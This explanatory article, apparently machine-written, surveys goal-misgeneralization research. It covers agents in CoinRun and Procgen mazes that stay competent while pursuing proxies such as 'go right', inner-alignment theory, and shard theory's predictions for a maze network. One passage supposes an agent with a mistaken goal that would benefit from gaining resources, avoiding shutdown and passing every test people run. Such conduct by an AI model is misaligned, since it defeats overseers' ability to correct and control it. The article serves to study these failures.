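# What maze-solving and CoinRun agents show about the goals that trained AI systems learn by mistake

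## Before 2021: game agents, proxies and the question of what was learned

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something other than what earned it reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations, using small neural networks that play simple video games. One agent runs to the end of a level and leaves the coin behind, and another heads for a corner of a maze when the cheese is elsewhere. Later researchers studied the internals of one of the maze networks and debated whether it supports shard theory, which predicts that a trained agent will hold several goals that different contexts trigger.

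The games are simple and the networks are tiny by current standards. But the intended goal and the mistaken one can each be described in a short phrase, so an observer can tell which one an agent is pursuing. Knowing what reward does to a network helps explain how the two goals can differ.

### How reward shapes a policy network

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Key Concepts in RL*, defines a policy as the rule an agent uses to choose its actions, and the return as the reward it accumulates. In a policy network, that rule is a neural network that takes in an observation of the game and outputs a probability for each action. The program then picks the next action at random according to those probabilities. What the network has learned is stored in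 its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin at the far right. In reinforcement learning, later rewards usually count for less. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), who introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, discounted future reward by a factor of 0.999 per step because a very good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. At that rate, a coin worth 10 points counts as 9.05 points from 100 steps away and 6.06 from 500.

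The game agents have two trained parts, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value of a situation, which is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps playing as it does now. Raw returns are noisy, and learning from them directly can be slow, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. Subtracting the critic's estimate from the return reduces the noise and leaves an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action turned out than the policy's average from the same situation.

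Suppose the agent stands in front of a saw, and the critic estimates the value of that state at 6. The agent jumps, survives and reaches the coin 100 steps later, for a discounted return of 9.05. In the simplest version of the calculation, the advantage is 9.05 − 6, or about +3, and training changes the weights so that jumping becomes more probable when the screen looks like that. If the agent had run into the saw, the return would have been 0 and the advantage −6, and running ahead would have become less probable. This way of assigning credit is crude, because a pointless hop on the way to the coin also gets some credit.

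In symbols, training moves the weights along the average of A × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that raises this probability fastest, and A is the advantage. A positive A makes the action more likely and a negative A makes it less likely. The larger the magnitude of A, the stronger this effect.

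Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO alternates between playing and updating. The current policy plays a batch of steps, the program computes an advantage for each step, and an optimizer then passes over the batch several times before the policy plays again. The critic trains alongside, by reducing the squared error of its estimates. Repeated passes over the same data can push a policy much too far, so PPO limits what any one batch can gain. If r is the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, the quantity to maximize at each step is

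min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.20 and a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability passes 0.24. The limit makes a large difference in practice. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without it.

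In this procedure, reward only scales the changes to the weights. The network does not receive it as input, so a researcher could switch it off after training without changing the agent's moves. In their post *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) pointed out that the agent also does not use the critic's value estimate to choose its actions directly, so the actor can take actions that the critic rates as poor. If a trained agent has anything like a goal, that goal is a property of the actor's weights, which nobody wrote by hand.

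### From pixels to channels

The agent in these games receives an image of 64 by 64 pixels with three colour values each, or 12,288 numbers. A convolutional network processes the image with filters, small grids of weights that each cover perhaps 3 by 3 pixels and slide across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the pixels under the filter by its weights and adds up the results to get one activation. All the activations from one filter form a channel, a grid laid out like a coarse map of the image. A filter that responds to yellow would produce a channel with high numbers where the coin is and low numbers elsewhere.

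Further layers apply new filters to the channels below them. Some steps also shrink the grid, so a single activation deep in the network can summarize a large patch of the screen. The last grids feed into ordinary layers that have separate weights for every position. Because a filter applies the same weights everywhere, it can detect a coin or a piece of cheese wherever it lies. The layers above can treat the top right of the picture differently from the bottom left. The architecture therefore allows the network to learn either an object or a place as a target.

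Langosco and colleagues put the actor and the critic on top of one shared convolutional network. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a later study of one of their maze agents, reports that each has 3.5 million parameters. The agents choose among five actions, which are moving in one of the four directions or doing nothing. They have no memory and see no earlier frames, so every move depends only on the current picture and the weights.

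### Games that build their own levels

Researchers long trained and tested game agents on the same levels, so they could not tell whether an agent had learned to play the game or memorized the levels. Agents that had mastered their training levels often failed badly on new ones. Cobbe and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so the supply is almost unlimited and experimenters can hold some levels back for testing. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new ones, and the gap was still noticeable at 16,000. The agents that did best got a new level in every episode, about two million levels in total.

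Procgen extended the idea to 16 games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) reported that agents needed to train on as many as 10,000 levels before their scores on old and new levels matched. They also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in older benchmarks. These agents became competent on the first several levels in most games, but shuffling the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

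Three Procgen games supply most of the early evidence on learned goals. In CoinRun, the player dodges saws, enemies and chasms on the way to a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for a single piece of cheese in mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. In Heist, the player uses keys to open coloured locks in a maze and reach the gem behind them. Langosco and colleagues usually trained on 100,000 levels, ten times the number that Procgen's designers had found sufficient, so memorisation is unlikely to explain their agents' behaviour.

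CoinRun's generator varies the platforms, crates and obstacles, but it always puts the coin at the far right. The test levels come from the same generator, so a high test score shows that an agent can cope with new terrain but not what goal it is pursuing. The coin's fixed position was a design choice. CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant in the 2018 paper, scatters several coins across the level, so going right would not be enough.

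### What a perfect score leaves open

The intended objective is what the agent was rewarded for in training, which in CoinRun was reaching the coin. A proxy is a feature that correlated with reward during training but can stop correlating with it later, such as the right-hand end of the level.

Consider two finished policies that are equally good at jumping and dodging. Each gets where it is heading in 95 levels out of 100. The first follows the rule "go to the coin" and the second the rule "go right". The coin pays 10 points and nothing else pays anything. During training both policies average 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points per level. Now the experimenter moves the coin to a random spot that the player can reach. The first policy still averages 9.5. The second scores only when the coin happens to lie on its route, and if that happens in one level out of four, it averages 0.95 × 0.25 × 10, or about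 2.4. (The 95 in 100 and the one in four are invented for the illustration.)

| Rule | Coin at the right-hand end, as in training | Coin at a random spot |
|---|---|---|
| "Go to the coin" | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| "Go right" | 9.5 | 2.4 |

Reward cannot separate the two rules during training, because PPO's updates depend on what happens in the levels the agent plays, and in those levels both rules lead to the same place and earn the same reward. Other rules, such as "go to the tall wall behind the coin", would do equally well. If one training level in fifty had its coin elsewhere, the rewards would differ slightly, with the coin rule earning 9.5 points and the other about 9.36.

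Inductive bias, the tendency of a given network and training method to arrive at some solutions more readily than others, must then settle the matter. The Procgen paper hints that networks may arrive at "go right" more readily. To find out what score is trivial to reach, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the screen masked out. They put the score in CoinRun at 5 points out of 10, which means the blind policies reached the coin in about half of the levels without seeing coin, saw or chasm. They could probably do that only by moving right and jumping, so a network can collect a good deal of reward this way before it learns what a coin looks like.

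According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization can arise only if the training levels are varied enough for the agent to learn skills that carry over to new levels, and some proxy tracks the intended objective in training but diverges from it afterwards. Both conditions are easily met, because almost any practical task needs varied training and complicated environments contain many proxies. They do not guarantee the failure, since an agent trained under both may still learn to go for the coin in CoinRun.

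This differs from the better-known problem of a badly chosen reward, in which an agent scores highly for doing something the designer didn't want. In CoinRun the reward is correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores poorly on the same reward it was trained with.

### The experiments as proposals

The theoretical worry came first. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, considered trained models that are themselves optimizers, which it called mesa-optimizers. Such a model searches for whatever scores well on an objective of its own. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger said the central distinction was between the loss function people use to train a model and the objective the model learns to follow internally. Outer alignment is the problem of matching the loss function to human goals, and inner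 alignment is the problem of matching the model's internal objective to the loss function. The 2019 paper gave no trained system as an example and described its work as "still only speculative".

Matthew Barnett proposed a test in the same year. An agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. It earns reward for each chest it opens, and each opening uses up a key. In training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so an agent that only gathers keys will run into enough chests along the way. The experimenter then makes keys plentiful and chests scarce. An agent that had learned to open chests would take only the keys it needed, while one that had learned to gather keys would keep gathering them long after they stopped being useful. Barnett compared this to the human craving for calories, which served people well when food was scarce.

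Barnett was taking up a suggestion that Hubinger had made a few days earlier. Hubinger imagined an agent that learns to solve small mazes in which a green arrow marks the exit, and then faces a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might get lost, which would be an ordinary failure of skill. It might find the exit. Or it might navigate expertly to the arrow, the outcome Hubinger wanted somebody to demonstrate. Langosco and colleagues credit both proposals, and adapted the key game from Heist and the maze test from Maze. Their maze reverses the roles, so that the object (the cheese) is the intended objective and the place where it always lay during training is the proxy. Only the designer's intentions make one the goal and not the other, and nothing in the training data reveals them.

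One objection is that such tests are rigged. If the experimenter makes two objectives identical in training, nobody should be surprised when the agent learns the "wrong" one. Hubinger anticipated this and asked for an environment where the coincidence would look natural. The objection applies less to Barnett's design than to the coin or the arrow, because gathering keys and opening chests are never quite the same, even in training.

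The proposed experiments also test only part of what the 2019 paper warned about, because an agent can run to the wrong place out of habit, without any internal search. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not address mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it.

### Why it matters which wrong goal

An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but one that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can do more harm, because it can use those skills to reach states that an incompetent agent would never reach by chance. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Langosco and colleagues described the threat as a non-random failure targeted at achieving a goal.

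The harm a mistakenly learned goal can do depends on the goal. In CoinRun, a designer can guess from the training levels that an agent may have learned to "go right", check by moving the coin, and correct the problem by moving the coin during training as well. The effects of that goal also end with the level. But suppose an agent learned a goal that no designer would think to list, or one that extended beyond its task, so that having more resources or no off switch would help it achieve the goal. Guessing at proxies would then be little use, and the agent might pass every test that people had thought to run. Sensible precautions would be ones that work without knowing the goal, such as restricting what the system can access, monitoring it in use and examining the network itself.

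Hubinger had this sort of question in mind in an earlier list of suggestions, *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, arguing that knowing which proxies models tend to use would show what forms of misalignment to expect and how to train against them. This knowledge is more useful if networks lean predictably towards certain kinds of proxy. If the choice is close to arbitrary, a sceptic could reasonably object that complex tasks offer so many proxies that training is bound to land on a wrong one, and that it helps little to learn which. Langosco and colleagues expected networks to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended objective or that turn up more often, but before 2021 nobody had a trained agent on which to test for such a tendency.

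## 2021–2022: agents that ignore the coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues ran four experiments with the same design. They trained an agent on levels where a proxy coincided with reward, moved it to levels where the two no longer coincided, and watched where it went. In CoinRun and the first maze experiment, the proxy was a direction or a place. In the second maze experiment it was the colour of the target, and in the key game it was an object the agent needed to get its reward.

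The agents were all trained in much the same way. Each usually played 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. A good CoinRun player finishes a level in 50 to 500 steps, so an agent probably played each level 4 to 40 times. One run took about 30 hours on a V100, a data-centre graphics chip. Training used Procgen's hard setting, made three passes over each batch of play, and included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, so that the policy would not settle on one move too early.

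A single training run could produce an odd goal by accident, because the network starts from random weights and learns from partly random play. Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with ten random seeds and saw the same behaviour each time. But all ten networks used the same architecture and training algorithm, so a different kind of network might behave differently.

### Running past the coin

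In the CoinRun test, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin from the right-hand end of the level to a random spot that the agent could reach. The agent still jumped over chasms and dodged enemies, but it carried on to the end of the level unless it happened to run into the coin on the way. They got the same result with a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published.

An agent like this collects plenty of coins anyway, because many of them lie on its route. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Over so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be luck, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the coin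 attracted the agent. Armstrong and colleagues thought it plausible that the agent had only learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, and a policy that survives longer will pass more coins. After the agent missed a coin, they found it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline. They measured how often an agent would pick up an invisible coin, which gives the success rate of a policy that ignores the coin. Their agent did slightly better than this in the test levels, even when every training level had its coin at the end.

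Their summary, that the agent "generally ignores the coin completely", is therefore slightly too strong. The coin may have weakly attracted the agent, or an unfamiliar object in the middle of a level may have changed the agent's moves in a way that happened to bring it to the coin more often. Any attraction was small and may be specific to these networks. When Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment with a different architecture in *Goal Misgeneralization*, they got nearly identical rewards with the coin visible and invisible.

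### Moving a few of the coins

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents, with the coin at a random spot in anywhere from 0% to 20% of the training levels and at the end of the others. They counted two kinds of failure. In a capability failure, the agent died or got stuck, so it reached neither the coin nor the end of the level. In goal misgeneralization, the agent missed the coin and went on to the end. They measured capability failures on the training levels and goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins.

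Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, by about two-thirds according to an early reader of the results. Moving it in more levels reduced misgeneralization further. The same reader noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often as the coin was moved in more levels, and wondered whether some had learned that they should do something harder than going right but couldn't yet do it.

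Changing 2% of levels can have this effect, even though the rules "go to the coin" and "go right" earn almost the same average reward on such a mixture. PPO updates the weights batch by batch and never compares those averages. Each time the agent runs past a coin and earns nothing, in a situation where the critic predicted a high return, the moves that led there get a large negative advantage. The other 98% of levels don't counteract these corrections, because going to the coin earns full reward there too. The corrections are rare but consistent, and over 200 million steps they probably add up.

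The 100,000 layouts in the original training varied in every respect except the coin's position. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which has its own cheese maze, calls levels that separate a true goal from a proxy "distinguishing levels". The agents trained on the CoinRun mixtures had met distinguishing levels of the same kind as the test levels. Their success shows how easily a designer can remove a proxy that is already known.

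### Cheese in the corner

Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese at a random spot. Its generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which joins neighbouring squares at random, without closing a loop, until all the squares are connected, so there is exactly one route between any two squares. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version where the cheese was always in the top-right corner, then tested it on the original version. The agent went to the top-right corner. Because only one route leads there, an agent that goes straight to the corner finds the cheese only if the cheese lies on that route.

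The experimenters then weakened the proxy by placing the cheese at random within a region at the top right, rather than always in the corner, and varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This surprised the experimenters, because by then the corner was a poor guide to where the cheese was.

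When the cheese is placed within a region of 5 by 5 squares at the top right of the maze, it has 25 possible positions if none of them is a wall, so it lies in the exact corner in about one level in 25. An agent that walked to the corner and stopped would miss most of its reward in training. To score well, it must also respond to the cheese, at least once it gets near. Something like "go to the top right, then find the cheese" therefore describes what it learned better than "go to the corner". A later team chose the network trained on the 5 by 5 region for close study.

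This result differs from the CoinRun one, where a small change to the training levels had a large effect, but the two changes were different in kind. In two per cent of the CoinRun levels, the coin could be anywhere, so the agent sometimes lost reward by running to the far end. In the maze, the cheese was never at the bottom left, even when its region was widened to 8 by 8 squares. Heading for the top right was still a good first move in every training level, and the agent never lost reward by doing it. Evidently, a few levels where a proxy fails can do more to correct an agent than many levels where the goal's position varies slightly but the proxy still works.

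### A yellow gem or a red line

In both games, the proxy was based on position. Langosco and colleagues also wanted a case in which position was no help, so they trained a maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each level. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could go for either the object with the right colour or the one with the right shape.

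The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 trials, so the true rate is probably between about 82% and 95%. The 89% excludes mazes where the agent had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The agent also occasionally got stuck in a corner. An earlier version of the experiment trained the agent on a yellow gem, then offered it a yellow star or a red gem. It almost always chose the yellow star, again following colour.

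The network's image input probably helps to explain this. At 64 by 64 pixels, each square of a maze 25 squares wide is only two or three pixels across, so a gem and a short diagonal line look much alike, while yellow and red remain easy to tell apart. The network can also detect colour from a single pixel, but it has to combine several to detect a shape. The preference for colour in this game may not carry over to larger images or other objects, a question that a much larger study later examined.

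Whether the agent made a mistake here depends on what its trainers wanted, because a reward for reaching yellow diagonal lines fits the goals of reaching yellow objects and reaching diagonal lines equally well. Langosco and colleagues counted the result as goal misgeneralization only if the trainers meant the agent to collect lines.

### More keys than chests

The fourth experiment was Matthew Barnett's key game, in which only opening chests earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

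In the test mazes, the agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although half of those keys had no chests to open. The detour also reduced the value of the chest rewards, because later rewards count for less. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its reward was much lower than in training, but reward also depends on the number of chests in a level, so the order in which the agent visited things is better evidence about its goal than the drop in reward.

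Barnett had expected agents to learn this habit because keys were scarce in training, and the critic may have reinforced it. Once the critic had learned that holding a key leads to reward, its estimate of future reward would rise when the agent picked one up, so training would credit the moves that led to the key even before the agent opened a chest.

"Collect as many keys as possible" is only one way to describe the result. An agent that followed the rule "collect all the keys, then open the chests" would behave the same way for most of a level. The two rules lead to different behavior only at the end, when the agent has every key and some chests are still closed. An agent that then opens them has learned part of the intended objective, though it pursues it in a wasteful order.

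Langosco and colleagues sorted their results into four kinds of proxy. CoinRun appears twice in the table because its actor and critic learned different kinds.

| Kind of proxy | Where it appeared | Intended objective | What the agent learned instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | CoinRun, actor | Reach the coin | Move right |
| Location | First maze; CoinRun, critic | Reach the cheese or coin | The top-right corner; the wall at the end |
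| Ambiguous feature | Second maze | Reach the yellow line | Reach the yellow object |
| Instrumental goal | Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys |

The researchers had expected agents to learn proxies that were simpler than the intended objective or that turned up more often. "Right" and "yellow" are plausibly simpler than "coin" and "yellow diagonal line". The keys fit less well, because they were the rarer of the two objects in training. They stood out instead because the agent could not earn any reward without them. Four experiments are too few to establish a pattern. The researchers said that the experiments show the failure exists and illustrate some of its causes, but do not prove it will occur in problems people care about, although they thought there were good arguments that it would.

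### An actor that goes right and a critic that responds to the wall

If the CoinRun agent has not learned to get the coin, it might have learned to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end of the level. In an ordinary level, both goals produce the same behavior, because the wall is at the far right and stops the agent there. Langosco and colleagues distinguished between the two goals by examining the system's two trained parts one at a time.

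They began with the critic. An attribution map shows, for each pixel in the picture, how much the critic's value estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly, so the parts that affect the estimate most stand out. In both training and test levels, the end wall stood out strongly, and the coin, enemies and saws stood out occasionally.

The direction of an effect on the maps was often hard to interpret. Saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the critic's estimate when they should have lowered it. The team therefore relied only on the size of the effects. From the maps alone, they could conclude that the wall affected the estimate more than the coin did, but the coin might still have had some effect. In a trace of a single test level, the estimate also rose far more when the agent was about to reach the far wall than it did around the coin.

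In a larger comparison, over 950 images, the critic assigned high value to the end wall and not to the coin. This would have predicted reward accurately during training, because the coin was always beside the wall. The wall is also much larger than the coin and easier to detect in a small picture.

If the actor had learned the same thing, it should have tried to reach the wall and stay there. If it had learned to move right instead, it should have kept going when nothing blocked it. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the wall, and it did so in all 114 trials. If the agent stopped at the wall 3% of the time or more, 114 trials without a stop would have been unlikely.

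The critic had therefore learned a location and the actor a direction. This is surprising at first, because the critic guides the actor's training and the two share a convolutional network. The training settings suggest how it can happen. Langosco and colleagues used a common refinement of the advantage calculation, which adds up the critic's prediction errors at each later step and gives less weight to the more distant ones. An error here is any reward plus any change in the critic's estimate that the critic had not predicted. With their settings, the weight falls by about 5% per step, so an error 20 steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

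Suppose an action brings the end wall into view sooner than the critic predicted. The critic's estimate rises sharply, and training makes the preceding moves more likely. Most of those are moves and jumps to the right. The actor can benefit from this without representing the wall. It only has to become more likely to move right, which works equally well in the long stretch before the wall appears. On this account, a critic that responds to the wall can train an actor to go right.

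### What to call the learned goal

These results make it harder to say that the CoinRun agent learned a single goal. "Get to the end of the level" describes its behaviour in every level that the ordinary generator produces. "Move right" describes the actor better, because it also predicts what happens at a permeable wall. "Reach the wall" describes the critic. None of the three is the intended objective, and they make different predictions in levels first built for the experiment.

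The actor is the better guide to what the agent will do, because it alone chooses the actions. The critic's proxy could still matter if someone resumed training on new levels, because the critic's estimates would help determine which actions became more likely, at least until the critic itself had adjusted. It could also matter if an engineer built a program that used the critic to choose between possible moves, as some game-playing programs do. That program might well head for walls, in which case the same trained weights would have produced a system with a different apparent goal.

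Even the actor's goal is less certain than the name "move right" suggests, because only one test supports that explanation, and it ruled out only one alternative. Researchers could test others, such as "move away from the left-hand edge". Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that other objectives might explain the behaviour in their experiments, and said that for their purposes it was enough to show that some plausible proxy existed. That standard is reasonable for showing that an agent learned the wrong goal, but it isn't enough for predicting how the agent will behave in a new kind of level.

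### Defining a goal from behaviour

Calling this behavior goal misgeneralization assumes that the agents have goals in some sense. A ball rolling down a hill also ends up in the same place each time, but nobody would say it has a goal. Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that would distinguish an agent competently pursuing the wrong goal from a policy that has merely broken down. They took the central idea from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018).

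Orseau and his co-authors started from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and treating it as if it acted on beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to explain by mechanism, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not account for the curve of its path. Either explanation works about equally well for a thermostat. AlphaGo's policy network, which picks moves in Go, is easier to explain by its goal, because "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of weights.

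To turn this into a calculation, an observer watches a path and asks how probable it is under each type of explanation. A device is a rule that maps what the system senses to what it does. An agent is something that usually takes the best action for some goal, with an allowance for mistakes. Since the observer does not know which rule or which goal is in play, the calculation averages over all of them, weighted by how likely each one seemed beforehand:

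p_agent(path) = sum over goals R of p(path | R) × prior(R)

p_device(path) = sum over rules d of p(path | d) × prior(d)

The first average is called the agent mixture and the second the device mixture. Orseau and colleagues tried them on a small grid with four coloured balloons as possible goals. When the system went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent mixture. The device mixture fitted far better when the system ran in circles for 25 steps, and it also fitted better when the system turned whenever it met a wall. A slow route could still count as goal-directed. One path took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, but the agent mixture still fitted it better because the balloon was so hard to reach by a simple rule.

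Langosco and colleagues use this comparison to define goal misgeneralization. A policy undergoes it if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agent is greater than p_device on average over the paths it takes there. If reward is low and the device mixture fits better, it is a capability failure. The calculation also gives each possible goal a probability proportional to prior(R) × p(path | R), so it can suggest which goal the agent is pursuing as well as whether it has one.

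An example shows why purposeful paths score well. Suppose a path has 20 moves, and each is the only best move towards a certain square. Averaged over all possible error rates, the probability of this path given that goal is 1 in 21. If 400 squares are equally likely to be the goal, this goal contributes 1/21 × 1/400, or about 1 in 8,400, to the agent mixture. A system choosing at random among four moves would produce the same path about once in a trillion attempts. A device does better than chance if a simple rule, such as "keep going until you hit a wall", produces the path, but it does badly if the path turns where nothing nearby would explain the turn.

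### Testing the definition on scripted paths

To check the definition, Langosco and colleagues generated four kinds of path in a 20-by-20 grid. One square served as the usual goal, as the top-right corner did in the maze. The device rules could use only the type of square directly ahead, not the system's position. The agent mixture's possible goals were every accessible square and the intended goal, wherever it was.

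| Kind of path | Intended goal | What the script does | Explanation that should fit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Usual square | Takes the shortest path to the usual square | Agent |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the usual square | Agent |
| Capability failure | Usual square | Moves at random for 50 steps, unless it meets a fixed route and follows it to the goal | Device |
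| Robust agent | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the intended goal | Agent |

The script for capability failure imitates a policy that has memorized one route from one starting point and cannot navigate from any other. Langosco and colleagues calculated both mixtures for these paths and reported that the experiment validated their definition.

However, the test used scripts rather than trained networks. Each purposeful path was an exact shortest path to a square, and the list of possible goals included every such square, so the agent mixture had an ideal candidate for each path. The test is a fair check that the definition works in clean cases, but it doesn't show whether the CoinRun and maze agents would meet it. Running the calculation on those agents would require a list of possible goals for a video game and a way to specify how an agent with each goal would play. The team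 considered training a new agent for every goal on the list but noted that this is usually impractical.

The choice of goals and rules also affects the answer. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent had to keep one goal throughout, the device mixture fitted this path about a trillion times better than the agent mixture. The agent mixture fitted far better once the calculation allowed for occasional changes of goal. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for such changes. This omission made no difference to their scripts, which never changed target, but a maze agent that went first towards the cheese and then towards the corner might be classified as a device.

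A single path also gives little evidence of whether an agent is pursuing an object or a place. If the mouse walks to the cheese, "go to the cheese" and "go to this square" explain the path equally well. Only paths from several levels, with the cheese in different places, can support one explanation over the other. The definition uses an average over many paths to compare agents with devices, and identifying the goal requires the same kind of average.

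Shah and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, which also requires the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new environment. They took this to mean that a little further training would be enough to make it do so. Otherwise, the failure is one of capability. A CoinRun agent might not meet this condition, because it has only ever needed to go right and might lack the skill to turn back for a coin. The evidence suggests that it is at least close to having that skill. After the usual training, Armstrong and colleagues gave an agent 100,000 more steps, one two-thousandth of the original training, on levels with randomly placed coins. They used a reward that the agent had inferred from images with one hint from a person, and its success rate rose to 71.70%.

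Neither definition requires an agent to represent its goal internally or to search for ways of reaching it. Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's policy network as an agent even when it only reacts to the current board, without looking ahead. The CoinRun and maze agents may work the same way. Langosco and colleagues did not show that any of them contains a search process, and their experiments examined almost nothing about how the actor works.

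## 2022–2023: shard theory's predictions and the maze agent's choices

An agent may learn more than one goal, though asking which goal it learned assumes only one. For the maze agent whose cheese lay in a 5 by 5 region during training, even the single description "go to the top right, then find the cheese" has two targets. According to shard theory, an agent has several goals, which different contexts trigger. In 2023 a team led by Alex Turner, one of the two people who proposed the theory, tested it on that maze network.

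### How reinforcement builds shards

Quintin Pope and Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 as an account of human values. Turner was then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises their essay of the same name. They define a value as an influence on decisions that past reinforcement created and certain contexts activate, and they call such an influence a shard. In the summary's example, somebody sees a friend smile and the brain's reward centre responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a friendship shard, which pushes the person towards similar choices in similar situations.

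*Shard Theory*, David Udell's overview from the same year, illustrates the process with a baby. The baby's first actions are close to random. When one of them lands a lollipop on its tongue, the sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit, which strengthens whatever computations ran in the last half-minute or so. One of these may have been "reach for the red disk in the middle of the view", which will now run more readily whenever a red disk appears. If crying brought the lollipop within reach, the circuit strengthens crying too, and the two computations can link into a chain. Udell calls these small computations subshards.

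The reward circuit in this story doesn't distinguish the computations that earned the lollipop from other recent ones, so it strengthens all of them. Over many repetitions, any computation that makes reward a little more likely becomes established. Udell therefore predicted that simple reinforcement-learning agents learn many proxies at once, as long as the network can represent them. Udell named two rival accounts, that an agent learns a single proxy more or less at random and that it always comes to pursue reinforcement itself.

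Udell expected more capable agents to work differently, because their shards could grow into planners that bargain with one another. If the shards bargained perfectly, the agent would behave much as if it were maximizing a single utility function, a fixed ranking of outcomes. A small maze network can therefore test only what the theory claims about simple agents. Udell thought the theory would probably not work out.

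Turner made the corresponding argument about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognizing trash, seeking it and putting it away, but does not tell the agent how good it is that the trash is gone. Turner concluded that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to primarily value the reward signal itself. He also argued that reward is better understood as a cause of changes in the network than as a measure of how good an outcome is. The latter claim is hard to dispute for PPO, where reward only scales the changes to the weights. But it does not establish the combined effect of many thousands of such changes, about which shard theory makes falsifiable claims.

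### What each view expects in the maze

During training, the mouse started at the bottom left and the cheese lay in the top-right region, so reward strengthened moves towards the top right early in a level and moves towards cheese a few squares away near the end. According to shard theory, reinforcing each kind of move could form a separate shard.

In an online discussion of *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Turner listed several claims of shard theory, three of which apply directly to this agent. First, the agent should have several goals, each activated by different contexts. Second, past reinforcement should indicate which contexts activate each goal, so the cheese should attract the mouse most when the mouse is near the cheese and when the cheese is near the top right. Third, each goal should consist of smaller circuits that an experimenter can alter separately.

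If the agent had a single goal, we would expect simpler behaviour. An agent that sought only the cheese would head for it wherever it was, and one that sought only the corner would not leave its route to get cheese. Either might make mistakes, but its target would not depend on the layout of the maze.

A third view is that training selects a reward-maximizing policy from all those the network could implement, with inductive bias only breaking ties. Turner argued that this view incorrectly predicts the behavior of the 5 by 5 network. The cheese was seldom in the corner itself during training, so selection for reward should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese.

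| | Shard theory | One learned goal | Strict selection for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the agent goes when the cheese is outside its usual region | Sometimes to the cheese, sometimes to the top right | Always to the same kind of target | To the cheese |
| What affects its choice | How closely the situation resembles ones that led to reward | At most, the number of steps to a target | At most, the number of steps to the cheese |
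| What an experimenter finds inside | Several circuits that can change separately | One target that the rest of the network serves | Nothing in particular |

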